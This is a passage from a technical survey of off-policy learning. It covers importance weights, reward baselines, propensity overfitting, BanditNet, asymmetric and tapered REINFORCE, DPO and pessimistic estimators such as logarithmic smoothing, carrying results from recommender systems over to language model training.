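The problem remains even though ratios above and below 1 partly cancel in a typical response. Suppose that at every position, whatever the preceding text, the token ratio averages 1 under the logging policy and has a variance of 0.05, so it typically differs from 1 by about 0.22. The average squared ratio is then 1.05 per token, and the average squared weight of a 200-token response is again $1.05^{200}$. This is the coverage number, so the worst-case variance of the IPS estimate is about 17,000 times that of an estimate for the logging policy. Most responses have a weight below 0.01, and a few have weights large enough to bring the average up to 1.

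Token-level weights avoid this growth, but they correct less of the difference between the old and new models. Suppose the old model opened 10% of its responses with "No" and the new one opens 50% that way. A whole-response weight includes a factor of 5 for every logged response that starts with "No", which restores the right balance. Token-level weights apply that factor only to the opening token. Later tokens get only their own ratios, so the continuations after "No" count a fifth as much in training as they should.

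| Weight | Size if every token ratio is 1.05 and responses have 200 tokens | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response ratio | About 17,000 | The frequency of complete responses |
| Token-level ratio | 1.05 | The choice of each token, given the text before it |
| Nguyen and colleagues, for a pair | 2.7 (capped) | The frequency of pairs, until the cap applies |
| WPO | Independent of the ratio | Nothing exactly; it favors pairs that the new model finds likely |

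The YouTube system's shortcut has the same structure as the token-level ratio, with videos in place of tokens.

### When an update leaves the best policy in place

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which of these corrections are necessary when responses have scores. They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,\omega(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\,\big], \qquad A(y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - b(x).$$

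$\omega$ is any weight on the whole response, and the baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from every reward for the same prompt. Without KL regularization, the middle term of $A$ is absent. An update is consistent if it is zero at the best policy $\pi^*$, so a model that reaches $\pi^*$ stays there.

According to their Proposition 1, a consistent update needs either a weight that, at the best policy, is proportional to the whole-response ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, or KL regularization and a baseline equal to $\beta\log Z(x)$, with the same $Z(x)$ as in the derivation of DPO.

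The proof looks at the next token after each possible beginning of a response. The update for that token vanishes only if the quantity $\mu(y)\,\omega(y)\,A(y)$, added up over all the ways to continue, divides among the possible next tokens in the same proportions as $\pi^*$. Applying this token by token makes the quantity proportional to $\pi^*(y)$ for complete responses, and so

$$\omega(y)\,A(y) = K\,\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

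for some constant $K$. Without KL regularization, the best policy never writes an inferior response, so any such response in the log must get a weight of zero unless its reward happens to equal the baseline. The whole-response ratio does exactly this. With KL regularization, $A(y)$ is the same for every response once the model reaches $\pi^*$, since the reward minus the KL term is then always $\beta\log Z(x)$. A baseline of that size makes $A$ zero everywhere, and the weights no longer matter. With any other baseline, $\omega$ has to supply the ratio.

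The A/B/C example confirms this. With the true rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy has probabilities of 0.469, 0.528 and 0.002. The reward minus the KL term is 0.54 for all three responses. With a baseline of 0.54, no logged response moves the policy, regardless of how often the logging policy wrote it. (A different baseline pulls an unweighted update toward or away from the logged responses.)

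Several scored responses to the same prompt are enough to estimate $Z(x)$, which is not known in advance. At the best policy, these responses all have the same regularized reward, so their average is the required baseline. A log with only one response per prompt, rated thumbs up or down, does not provide such groups.

The proposition covers scored responses with a single weight each. It does not rule out updates that weight tokens separately, and it does not apply directly to DPO, WPO or the method of Nguyen and colleagues. The KL route also requires each action to have only one possible result, as when a model appends a token to its own text. If a tool or another person replies unpredictably, the regularized reward is no longer the same for all outcomes.

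Consistency also says nothing about whether training reaches the best policy. Cao and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for the KL route with the group average as the baseline, but it requires data that cover every policy the model could represent. The algorithm needs no importance weights, yet its guarantee still depends on their average size. (Shifting the baseline can relax this requirement.)

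### Large catalogs and the difficulty of optimization

Recommender research has found a different drawback of importance-weighted objectives, one that remains even when the propensities are known. Aouali and Sakhi compare IPS-type objectives with weighted log-likelihoods, which replace the new policy's probability with its logarithm. Their most successful version maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{r_i}{\max\{\mu(a_i \mid x_i),\,\tau\}}\,\log\pi(a_i \mid x_i).$$

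This still divides by the propensity and differs from the gradient of clipped IPS only in lacking the factor $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$. That factor makes the IPS gradient nearly zero for a good action whose current probability is tiny, so the action's probability hardly rises. In a constructed problem with $K$ actions and a policy that starts out uniform, gradient ascent on IPS stays at a value of at most 0.1, where the best possible is 1, for about $K/50$ steps, or 20,000 steps for a million actions. IPS can also have exponentially many poor local maxima, whereas the log-likelihood has none if the policy's scores are linear in the trainable parameters, as when only the last layer of a network is trained.

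With unlimited data and $\tau = 0.1$, maximizing the log-likelihood gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.04, proportional to their clipped rewards. The most likely action is therefore B, which clipped IPS would also choose. Without the propensities, as in the simple objective of Ma and colleagues, the most likely action would be A.

Aouali and Sakhi tested the methods on catalogs of 60,000 films, 200,000 live streams and a million books. The logging policy chose among 100 items for each user, and the reward was 1 if the chosen item belonged to a hidden half of the user's history. The results of IPS-type methods varied greatly with the batch size and learning-rate schedule. The log-likelihood methods were stable and found better policies on all three datasets, even though their objectives are useless as estimates of a policy's value. Restricting the IPS policy to the 100 items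 that the logging policy could have shown made it far more reliable, which supports the diagnosis that the large search space was the obstacle.

The researchers also tested two forms of pessimism, the variance penalty of Swaminathan and Joachims and London and Sandler's pull toward the logging policy's parameters. Neither beat the clipped log-likelihood at any of the strengths tested. A quadratic pull makes the objective easy to optimize only when the pull dominates, and the learned policy then barely improves on the logging policy. With catalogs of 500 items or fewer, clipped IPS learned faster at first, but the log-likelihood still performed better in the end.

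These findings apply less directly to language models, even though language models have a far larger action space. Tuning starts from a reference policy that already produces reasonable responses, whereas the proof of slow progress assumes a uniform starting policy. Tuning also usually updates many layers at once, so the guarantee against local maxima no longer holds. WPO drops the propensity, which the best method in the recommender study retains. It keeps the factor identified as the problem in that study, but averages over tokens, which prevents the factor from vanishing.

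A recommender can also make better use of the trained policy than a language model can. The clipped log-likelihood is not consistent in Cao and colleagues' sense, because its optimum spreads probability over all rewarded actions. In the A/B/C example, sampling from that optimum earns 0.55, while always taking its most likely action earns 0.6. A recommender can find the most likely action by scoring the whole catalog, but a language model cannot search all possible texts for the most probable one, and picking the most likely token at each step does not reliably find it.

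## How the reward baseline decides whether a model copies or avoids its training data

Many training methods subtract a fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward before they update the policy. If the policy being trained generated the responses, the baseline has no effect on the average update, because $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(a \mid x)] = 0$. If an older policy $\mu$ generated them, the average of the same gradient over $\mu$'s responses is generally not zero. A low baseline then makes the model more likely to produce the recorded responses, and a high one makes it less likely to, regardless of their quality. Importance weights remove this effect when data are unlimited, but not on a finite log.

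### Propensity overfitting

Suppose a log has many prompts, each seen once, and each prompt has four possible responses. The logging policy chose uniformly, so every propensity is 0.25. Every response has a reward of 0.2, so every policy has a true value of 0.2. A large model can memorize the log and always give the recorded response. Its importance weights are then all $1/0.25 = 4$, and its IPS estimate is $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$.

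Subtracting 0.5 from every reward makes each one −0.3. The copying policy then scores −1.2, and a policy that avoids every recorded response scores 0, the best possible score.

| Policy | Average weight | IPS with rewards of 0.2 | IPS with rewards of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the log | 4 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Chooses uniformly | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Avoids the log | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is propensity overfitting, which Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), distinguish from ordinary overfitting to noisy rewards. The example above has no noise. In their example, there are $k$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, the logging policy is uniform, and the right output earns 2 while any other earns 1. If no input appears twice, copying the log scores at least $k$, although no policy can really earn more than 2. After subtracting 2 from every reward,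 avoiding the log scores 0, the same as answering perfectly.

The average weight $S = \frac1n\sum_i w_i$ helps to detect the problem. For any policy chosen without looking at the log, its expected value is 1, so a value far from 1 suggests that the policy has fitted the logging policy's choices. The self-normalized estimator divides by it:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

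The copying policy now gets $0.8/4 = 0.2$, or $-1.2/4 = -0.3$ after the subtraction, and both are correct. The estimate is a weighted average of recorded rewards, so it always stays within their range, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the estimate. The estimate has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

Self-normalization does not correct the estimate when a rare response happened to get a high reward. In the A/B/C log, "always C" has one record with a weight of 100 among 100 records, so $S$ is 1 and dividing by it leaves the estimate at 1.0.

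### BanditNet

The self-normalized estimate is a ratio of two sums over the whole log, so a small batch of records does not give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, solved this problem with a method called BanditNet. Suppose the policy with the best self-normalized estimate has an average weight of $S^*$. Among all policies with that average weight, it must also have the best IPS estimate. One can therefore maximize IPS subject to the constraint $S = S^*$, and the Lagrangian of this problem is

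$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i r_i - b\left(\frac1n\sum_i w_i - S^*\right) = \frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(r_i - b) + b\,S^*.$$

For a fixed multiplier $b$, the last term does not depend on the policy. The remaining terms are ordinary IPS with a baseline of $b$, which works with small batches.

Nobody knows $S^*$ or the right $b$ in advance, so BanditNet trains one policy for each of several values of $b$, then computes each policy's $S$ and keeps the policy with the best self-normalized estimate on the training log. The search is orderly because a higher baseline never leads to a higher $S$. This is true because, when two policies are trained with different baselines, each must score at least as well as the other under its own baseline.

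Joachims and colleagues describe the method in terms of losses rather than rewards. The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and they subtract a constant $\lambda$ from it. If the reward is 1 minus the loss, this is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of $1-\lambda$ from the reward.

In BanditNet's test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the logging policy mislabeled about 49% of the training images. The test error of a neural network trained on its log fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew. With enough data, the network matched the same network trained on the correct labels. The search covered $\lambda$ from 0.65 to 1.05, and values from 0.8 to 1.0, or reward baselines from 0.2 down to 0, worked well. With $\lambda = 0$, a reward baseline of 1, the network did worse than the logging policy.

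REINFORCE often uses the expected reward of the policy being trained as its baseline. For the best networks, this was between 0.87 and 0.92, far outside the good range. That is surprising because setting the gradient of the self-normalized estimate to zero gives a multiplier equal to the trained policy's own estimated value. The probable reason is that the network can memorize the log. The same policy then fits best for any baseline strictly between 0 and 1. It gives the recorded label if that label was right and some other label if it was wrong. The baseline mainly affects how the network reaches that policy during training. At 0.9, a right label counts for 0.1 and a wrong one for −0.9, so the network mostly learns which labels to avoid.

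The standard error of $S$ was below 0.013 for every trained network, so Joachims and colleagues suggest discarding any policy whose $S$ is below 0.974 or above 1.026.

### When one constant cannot work

*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) explains why BanditNet's constant baseline suits classification but may fail elsewhere. The paper calls an objective action-stable if the same predictions fit best whichever action the logging policy drew. IPS with a baseline is action-stable only if the best action is the only one whose reward exceeds the baseline.

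Suppose one prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and another has two with rewards of 0.3 and 0.1. With a baseline of 0.5, a large model copies the logged response to the first prompt and avoids the logged response to the second. If the logging policy chose at random, the model picks the better response half the time. No single baseline works for both prompts, because the first needs one between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second needs one between 0.1 and 0.3. A separate baseline for each prompt would work, but finding those baselines is generally as hard as learning the rewards.

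For two actions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall on the training contexts is at least

$$\tau\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_u(x)\,\Delta(x)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest propensity, $p_u(x)$ is the probability that the objective is unstable in context $x$, and $\Delta(x)$ is the gap between the two mean rewards. In the example, this is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, which is exactly what copying or avoiding at random costs. The bound grows as the logging policy becomes more uniform, although randomness normally makes a log more informative.

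Fitting a reward model by squared error is action-stable, because the same reward predictions fit best whichever action the log contains. On CIFAR-10, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared a reward baseline of −0.1, which makes every recorded label look worth copying, with one of 0.1, which separates right labels from wrong ones. The policy trained with −0.1 had a much larger error due to missing feedback. When logging was uniform, a reward model did best. With the logging policy from the BanditNet experiment, it did about as well as the policy trained with the 0.1 baseline.

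This account does not fully explain the BanditNet results, because any baseline between 0 and 1 is stable on CIFAR-10, yet some worked much better than others. It also assumes that every action has a propensity above some fixed minimum. No language model meets this condition over all possible texts, so the advantage of reward models in these experiments may not carry over to language models.

### A better constant for evaluation

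Estimating the value of a given policy is a different task from choosing a policy, and here a constant can do better than self-normalization. The estimator

$$\hat V_b(\pi) = b + \frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(r_i - b)$$

adds the baseline back and is unbiased for any $b$ fixed in advance. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, derived the constant that minimizes its variance:

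$$b^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, wr)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2r] - \mathbb{E}[wr]}{\mathbb{E}[w^2] - 1}.$$

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that for large logs, self-normalization behaves like this estimator with $b$ set to the policy's true value. Its variance therefore exceeds the minimum, reached at $b=b^*$, by about $\mathrm{Var}(w)\,(V(\pi)-b^*)^2/n$.

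The difference can be large. If a policy writes B and C half the time each, and every response in the A/B/C example always earns its true mean, the policy's value is 0.5 but $b^*$ is 0.403. This is close to C's reward of 0.4 because C causes nearly all the variation in the weights. With 10,000 records, the standard error is about 0.020 for plain IPS, 0.005 for self-normalization and 0.0016 for the best constant.

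The evaluator has to estimate $b^*$ from the log, which introduces a small bias unless the estimate comes from separate records. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalization a convenient default for very small logs. Their theorem applies to a policy fixed in advance, so it does not rule out propensity overfitting. In the four-response log, the second formula gives the copying policy a baseline of 0.16 and an estimated value of 0.32, although its true value is 0.2.

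### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Developers often train language models on tasks such as mathematics by sampling several answers to each problem and rewarding the correct ones. A constant baseline can also separate right answers from wrong ones in this setting. A problem may have many correct answers, but the model can copy any of them without harm.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when an older policy wrote the responses and training uses no importance weights. The objective is

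$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[(r(x,a) - b)\,\log\pi(a \mid x)\big].$$

Ma and colleagues' simple objective for advertising logs uses weights of $r_i + \epsilon$, which is the special case where the baseline is $-\epsilon$. Arnal and colleagues examine the full range of baselines and find a threshold at the logging policy's average reward, $V^\mu$.

If $b < V^\mu$ and the policy can set each response's probability separately, training converges to

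$$\pi(a) = \frac{\max\{\mu(a)\,(r(a) - b) - \tau,\; 0\}}{V^\mu - b},$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is at least as good as $\mu$. As $b$ rises, more responses drop to zero. Once $b$ reaches $V^\mu$, all the probability normally goes to the single response with the highest $\mu(a)(r(a)-b)$, which need not be the one with the highest reward. Above the threshold, the result can also depend on where training started.

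Suppose C's recorded reward of 1 in the A/B/C log is accurate, which makes C the best response. The logging policy's average reward is then 0.534.

| Baseline | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.655 | 0.326 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.147 |
| 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.534 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0.5, C survives. If the new policy then generates the responses for a second round of training, C's probability rises from 15% to 46%, and a third round raises it to 81%. With a baseline of 0.53, the first round eliminates C permanently. With a baseline of 0, C survives, but its probability grows slowly and is only about 3% after two rounds. Arnal and colleagues prove that, in general, repeated training reaches the best response only if the baseline is below a second threshold, which can be lower than $V^\mu$.

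Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on the MATH dataset of 12,500 high-school problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The baseline was the average reward of eight answers to the same problem plus a constant $\delta_V$. The policy that generated the answers was replaced with the current one only every 250 updates. Accuracy on the training problems tended to rise as $\delta_V$ approached zero from below. When $\delta_V$ was zero or higher, accuracy eventually collapsed, and it did so sooner at larger values. All seven Llama runs with $\delta_V = 0$ collapsed, while training was more stable in the seven runs with $\delta_V = -0.1$, the value they recommend.

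Lowering the baseline can make the model learn to imitate wrong answers. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, their average reward is −1, and setting the baseline 0.1 below that average gives each answer a weight of +0.1. Without the shift, each weight would be zero and the model would not learn from these answers.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks. GRPO, a widely used method that compares each answer with the average for its group, averaged 46.4. Asymmetric REINFORCE led by 9 points on MATH500 but trailed by about 4 on AIME25, a set of much harder competition problems.

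### Letting failures fade out

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) traces the collapse to responses with negative weights. Without importance weights, the objective contains the term $-|r|\log\pi(a)$ for each failure. This term has no upper limit, so the model can keep improving its score forever by making one bad response less likely. The process stops on its own when the data come from the current policy, because a response that has become rare no longer appears in them.

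Lowering the baseline until no reward is negative also prevents collapse, but then the model can't learn from failures what to avoid. Tapered REINFORCE keeps negative rewards for failures and gives each failure the weight $\min\{\pi(a)/\mu(a), 1\}$, so a failure has less influence as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Successes always get a weight of 1, so a success has its full effect even when the model is currently unlikely to produce it, unlike under IPS.

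The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the GSM8K problems, with 16 answers per problem written in advance and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's outputs lacked a readable answer. DPO did much better, and tapered REINFORCE did best. Training on correct answers alone was stable but clearly worse than training on the incorrect answers too.

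Importance weights without a cap performed about as well in the standard setting. The cap mattered when failures made up 60% of the data and the limit on the size of each update was much looser. Training with uncapped weights then raised the model's rate of bad solutions from 12% to 31%, while the tapered version still improved on the starting model.

The baseline still matters, because it changes the relative influence of successes and failures. With rewards of 1 and −1, a share $p$ of successes and a baseline $b$, the effective share of successes is

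$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b) + (1-p)(1+b)}.$$

On both GSM8K and MATH, accuracy was highest when $\tilde p$ was around 10% to 20%. A baseline equal to the average reward, $2p-1$, always makes $\tilde p$ exactly one half, so the best baseline for tapered REINFORCE is well above the average. In a dataset with equal numbers of successes and failures, the average reward is 0 and the best baseline is between 0.6 and 0.8. Asymmetric REINFORCE needs a baseline below the average because nothing else limits the influence of failures. Tapered REINFORCE shrinks the weights of failures automatically, so a model can learn much more from them.

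For long texts, this shrinking can happen very fast, because the probability ratios of the tokens multiply together.

### A shifted baseline as a form of pessimism

Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[\log\pi(a \mid x)]$ to the objective, which rewards imitating the recorded responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore classifies asymmetric REINFORCE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a regularizer. Cao and colleagues show that, with KL regularization, the extra term also makes the method pessimistic.

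The sign of the shift is easy to confuse because its notation varies between papers. For example, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes asymmetric REINFORCE with a positive shift and classifies it as a method that favors failures, which is the reverse of what Arnal and colleagues recommend.

| Work | Number that multiplies the update | Change that favors copying the log |
|---|---|---|
| Joachims and colleagues | Loss − $\lambda$ (to be minimized) | Higher $\lambda$ |
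| Arnal and colleagues | Reward − (average + $\delta_V$) | Negative $\delta_V$ |
| *Don't Let Gains FADE* | Reward − (average + $\delta$) | Negative $\delta$ |
| Le Roux and colleagues | Reward − $c$ | Lower $c$ |
| Cao and colleagues | Regularized reward − (average − $\delta$) | Positive $\delta$ |

Cao and colleagues replace the reward with the regularized reward $R_\pi = r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Without this KL term, their Proposition 1 rules out the group average as a consistent baseline. Since $\nabla R_\pi = -\beta\,\nabla\log\pi$, the update with a group-average baseline is gradient descent on the variance of $R_\pi$ among the responses to a prompt. With the shift, the full loss is

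$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\mu}(R_\pi) \;-\; \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[\log\pi(a \mid x)].$$

As in DPO, we can treat $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a reward model implied by the policy. The first term is then proportional to $\mathrm{Var}_\mu(r-\hat r)$, which measures how badly the implied rewards fit the recorded ones, ignoring a constant offset. The second term is the supervised loss that others have added to DPO. The same algebra used in that work shows that this loss is small when even the best policy under $\hat r$ would improve little on the logging policy. Training is pessimistic because it favors rewards that fit the data and predict as little improvement as possible.

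This objective is a minimum over reward models of a maximum over policies. Swapping the minimum and maximum gives a policy that does well under the most cautious reading of the data. As with DPO, the swap requires a kind of convexity. If the model can represent two policies, it must also be able to represent their normalized product $\pi_1^{\alpha}\pi_2^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not satisfy this condition.

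When the condition holds, the method has a single-policy guarantee, whereas the proof for the unshifted baseline requires data that cover every policy the model can represent. The theorem uses a small shift of $\frac{m-1}{2m\sqrt n}$ for $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each, or about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. Arnal and colleagues' experiments used a much larger shift of 0.1 and no KL term, so they do not test the theorem directly.

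A short calculation connects the shift to chi-squared preference optimization. If the policy can set each response's probability separately, the update stops when $\mu(a)\,(R_\pi(a) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[R_\pi] + \delta) = \delta\,\pi(a)$ for every response. Dividing by $\mu(a)$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \delta\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)} + \text{constant}.$$

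If the reference policy generated the data, this is the link function of χPO, where $\beta$ weights the KL divergence and $\delta$ weights the chi-squared term. In the A/B/C log with both set to 0.1, C again ends up at 4.2%. As long as the baseline is below every reward, asymmetric REINFORCE without a KL term gives the solution under a pure chi-squared penalty. Its probability ratio is $1 + (r - V^\mu)/\delta$, with $\delta = V^\mu - b$.

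χPO and a shifted baseline have the same optimum in this idealized setting. χPO's loss includes the probability ratio of a whole response, which can make training unstable for long texts. With a shifted baseline, the loss contains only log probabilities, but training requires several scored responses to each prompt, which most preference datasets do not have.

### Whether DPO escapes the problem

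DPO has no baseline to choose. It compares two responses to the same prompt, so any constant added to both rewards cancels. Self-normalization has a similar property, as Gupta and colleagues show by writing out its gradient:

$$\nabla\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,(r_j - r_i)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_j \mid x_j)}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}.$$

Only differences between rewards appear, as if the log were a set of comparisons. But these comparisons are between different contexts, so responses to an easy prompt with high rewards still look better than responses to a hard one. DPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it also cancels constants that vary from prompt to prompt. This solves the example where one prompt had rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, another had 0.3 and 0.1, and no single baseline worked for both.

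But canceling the constant leaves the total probability of the pair undetermined. Suppose the reference policy gives four responses a probability of 0.25 each, and the log contains one comparison between two of them. A policy that gives the preferred response 0.40 and the rejected one 0.20 has the same DPO loss as a policy that gives them 0.04 and 0.02. The second policy puts 94% of its probability on the two responses that don't appear in the log. Self-normalization has the same problem, since dividing every recorded action's probability by ten leaves the estimate unchanged, which is why BanditNet checks $S$ separately.

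The equivalent check for DPO would be the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the dataset's responses, provided that the reference policy generated them. Nguyen and colleagues saw this average fall during training. But it is hard to interpret for long responses, because most of its expected value of 1 comes from a few very large ratios, which will usually be missing from a finite dataset. A low average is then normal even for a policy that has not overfitted.

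Le Roux and colleagues likewise note that DPO's objective can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. Adding a supervised loss counters this because that loss depends on the probability of each recorded response, not only on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses.

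## From pessimistic recommendation to off-policy training of reasoning models

In this case, some of the same researchers carried the idea from recommenders to language models. Otmane Sakhi and Imad Aouali, who work on recommendation at the advertising company Criteo, helped develop a cautious way to estimate a new policy's value from logged data. Two years later, they and two colleagues used the same principle to explain why some methods can train reasoning models on old data without importance weights.

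### Lower confidence bounds for recommendations

An operator who always shows the item with the highest predicted reward will tend to be disappointed, because the highest of many noisy predictions is probably an overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and C in the A/B/C log is an example of it. Jeunen and Goethals (2021), in *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation*, counter it by ranking items by a lower confidence bound,

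$$\hat r(x,a) - \alpha\,\hat s(x,a),$$

where $\hat s$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's uncertainty about that item and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Their reward model is a ridge regression, a linear model that pulls its coefficients toward zero. It has exact formulas for both quantities.

Suppose that in the A/B/C log this pull counts for a tenth of a record and that single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimates are then 0.50 ± 0.06 for A, 0.60 ± 0.09 for B and 0.91 ± 0.48 for C. With $\alpha = 1$ the lower bounds are 0.44, 0.51 and 0.43, so the operator picks B. The operator would still pick C if $\alpha$ were below about 0.8, and would pick the safe but mediocre A if it were above about 3. A survey, *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023), lists this need to tune $\alpha$ as a drawback.

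Systems that learn while they run usually favor items with a high *upper* confidence bound instead, because trying an uncertain item provides information. Learning from a fixed log provides no new information of this kind. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends the lower bounds from single recommendations to ranked lists. It also notes that the exact Bayesian formulas require a prior chosen in advance and often work only for particular kinds of model.

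Jeunen and Goethals tested pessimism in simulated environments, as they explain in the journal version, *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* (2022). It significantly improved recommendations across a wide range of settings, and helped most when the logging policy had little randomness, the log was small and the catalog was large. Language models have an extreme version of the large-catalog problem.

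### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, apply pessimism to the IPS estimate instead of to a reward model. For rewards between 0 and 1, their estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{LS}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\big(1+\lambda\, w_i r_i\big).$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes plain IPS. A positive $\lambda$ hardly changes small weighted rewards but shrinks large ones a lot. The table shows how much one record with a reward of 1 adds to the sum.

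| Importance weight | Plain IPS | Weight capped at 10 | Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 46 |

C's only record has a weight of 100. Averaging over the 100 records in the log gives "always C" a value of 1.0 under plain IPS and 0.24 under the smoothed estimate. If every A record earned 0.5 and every B record 0.6, the smoothed estimates for "always A" and "always B" would be 0.48 and 0.55, so the operator would pick B. Unlike a cap, the logarithm still gives a weight of 1,000 more influence than a weight of 100, and it has a usable gradient everywhere.

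The connection to the variance penalty of Swaminathan and Joachims is visible in the series expansion. With $u = wr$ and $\lambda u < 1$,

$$\frac1\lambda\log(1+\lambda u) = u - \frac{\lambda}{2}u^2 + \frac{\lambda^2}{3}u^3 - \dots$$

The second term penalizes the average squared weighted reward, and the later terms add higher powers. Sakhi and colleagues found the formula by deriving a performance bound for a family of modified IPS estimators and then looking for the tightest version. The best choice caps each weighted reward at $1/\lambda$ when the bound uses only the average and the average square, and is the logarithm when the bound uses every power.

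The guarantee has a short proof. Each $u_i$ has an average of $V(\pi)$ under the logging policy and the records are independent, so the product of all the terms $1+\lambda u_i$ has an average of $(1+\lambda V(\pi))^n$. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and using $\log(1+z)\le z$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

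$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V_{\text{LS}}(\pi) - \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

For the A/B/C log at 95% confidence, the deduction is 0.30, or 0.41 if the bound has to hold for "always A", "always B" and "always C" at once. The bound behind POEM deducted more than 3 for "always B", although that bound covers a whole class of policies. Because the new deduction is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest smoothed estimate also has the best guaranteed value, and the operator doesn't need to calculate any variances.

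When the operator picks the best of $m$ policies this way, its shortfall from the truly best one, $\pi^*$, is at most

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{u^2}{1+\lambda u}\right] + \frac{2\log(2m/\delta)}{\lambda n},$$

where $u$ is the weighted reward under $\pi^*$. The expectation never exceeds the coverage number of $\pi^*$. Like the theorem for χPO, this is a single-policy guarantee.

The estimator also behaves well in the A/B/C log when the operator may choose any mixture of responses. The mixture with the highest smoothed estimate satisfies

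$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} = \frac1\lambda\left(k - \frac{1}{r(a)}\right)$$

for every response it uses, where the constant $k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, B gets 90%, C gets 10% and A gets nothing, for a true value of 0.58. The KL solution never got above 0.531.

### Results and extensions

Sakhi and colleagues tested the method on classification datasets converted into logs, not on real recommendations. On one dataset, they measured how far each guaranteed value was from the policy's true value. With 256 records, the gap was 36% for logarithmic smoothing, 37% for the strongest earlier method and 92% for the bound of Swaminathan and Joachims. With 16,384 records, the gaps were 3.5%, 4.1% and 13.8%. The strongest earlier method, which adds a constant to every propensity, had therefore already achieved most of the improvement over Swaminathan and Joachims's bound.

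Another test, closer to an operator's actual decision, involved choosing among a faulty logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies trained on the log. In 110 trials on 11 datasets, plain IPS and self-normalized IPS sometimes picked a policy worse than the one already running, while the pessimistic methods never did. Of the pessimistic methods, logarithmic smoothing found the best policy most often, at about the same rate as self-normalized IPS.

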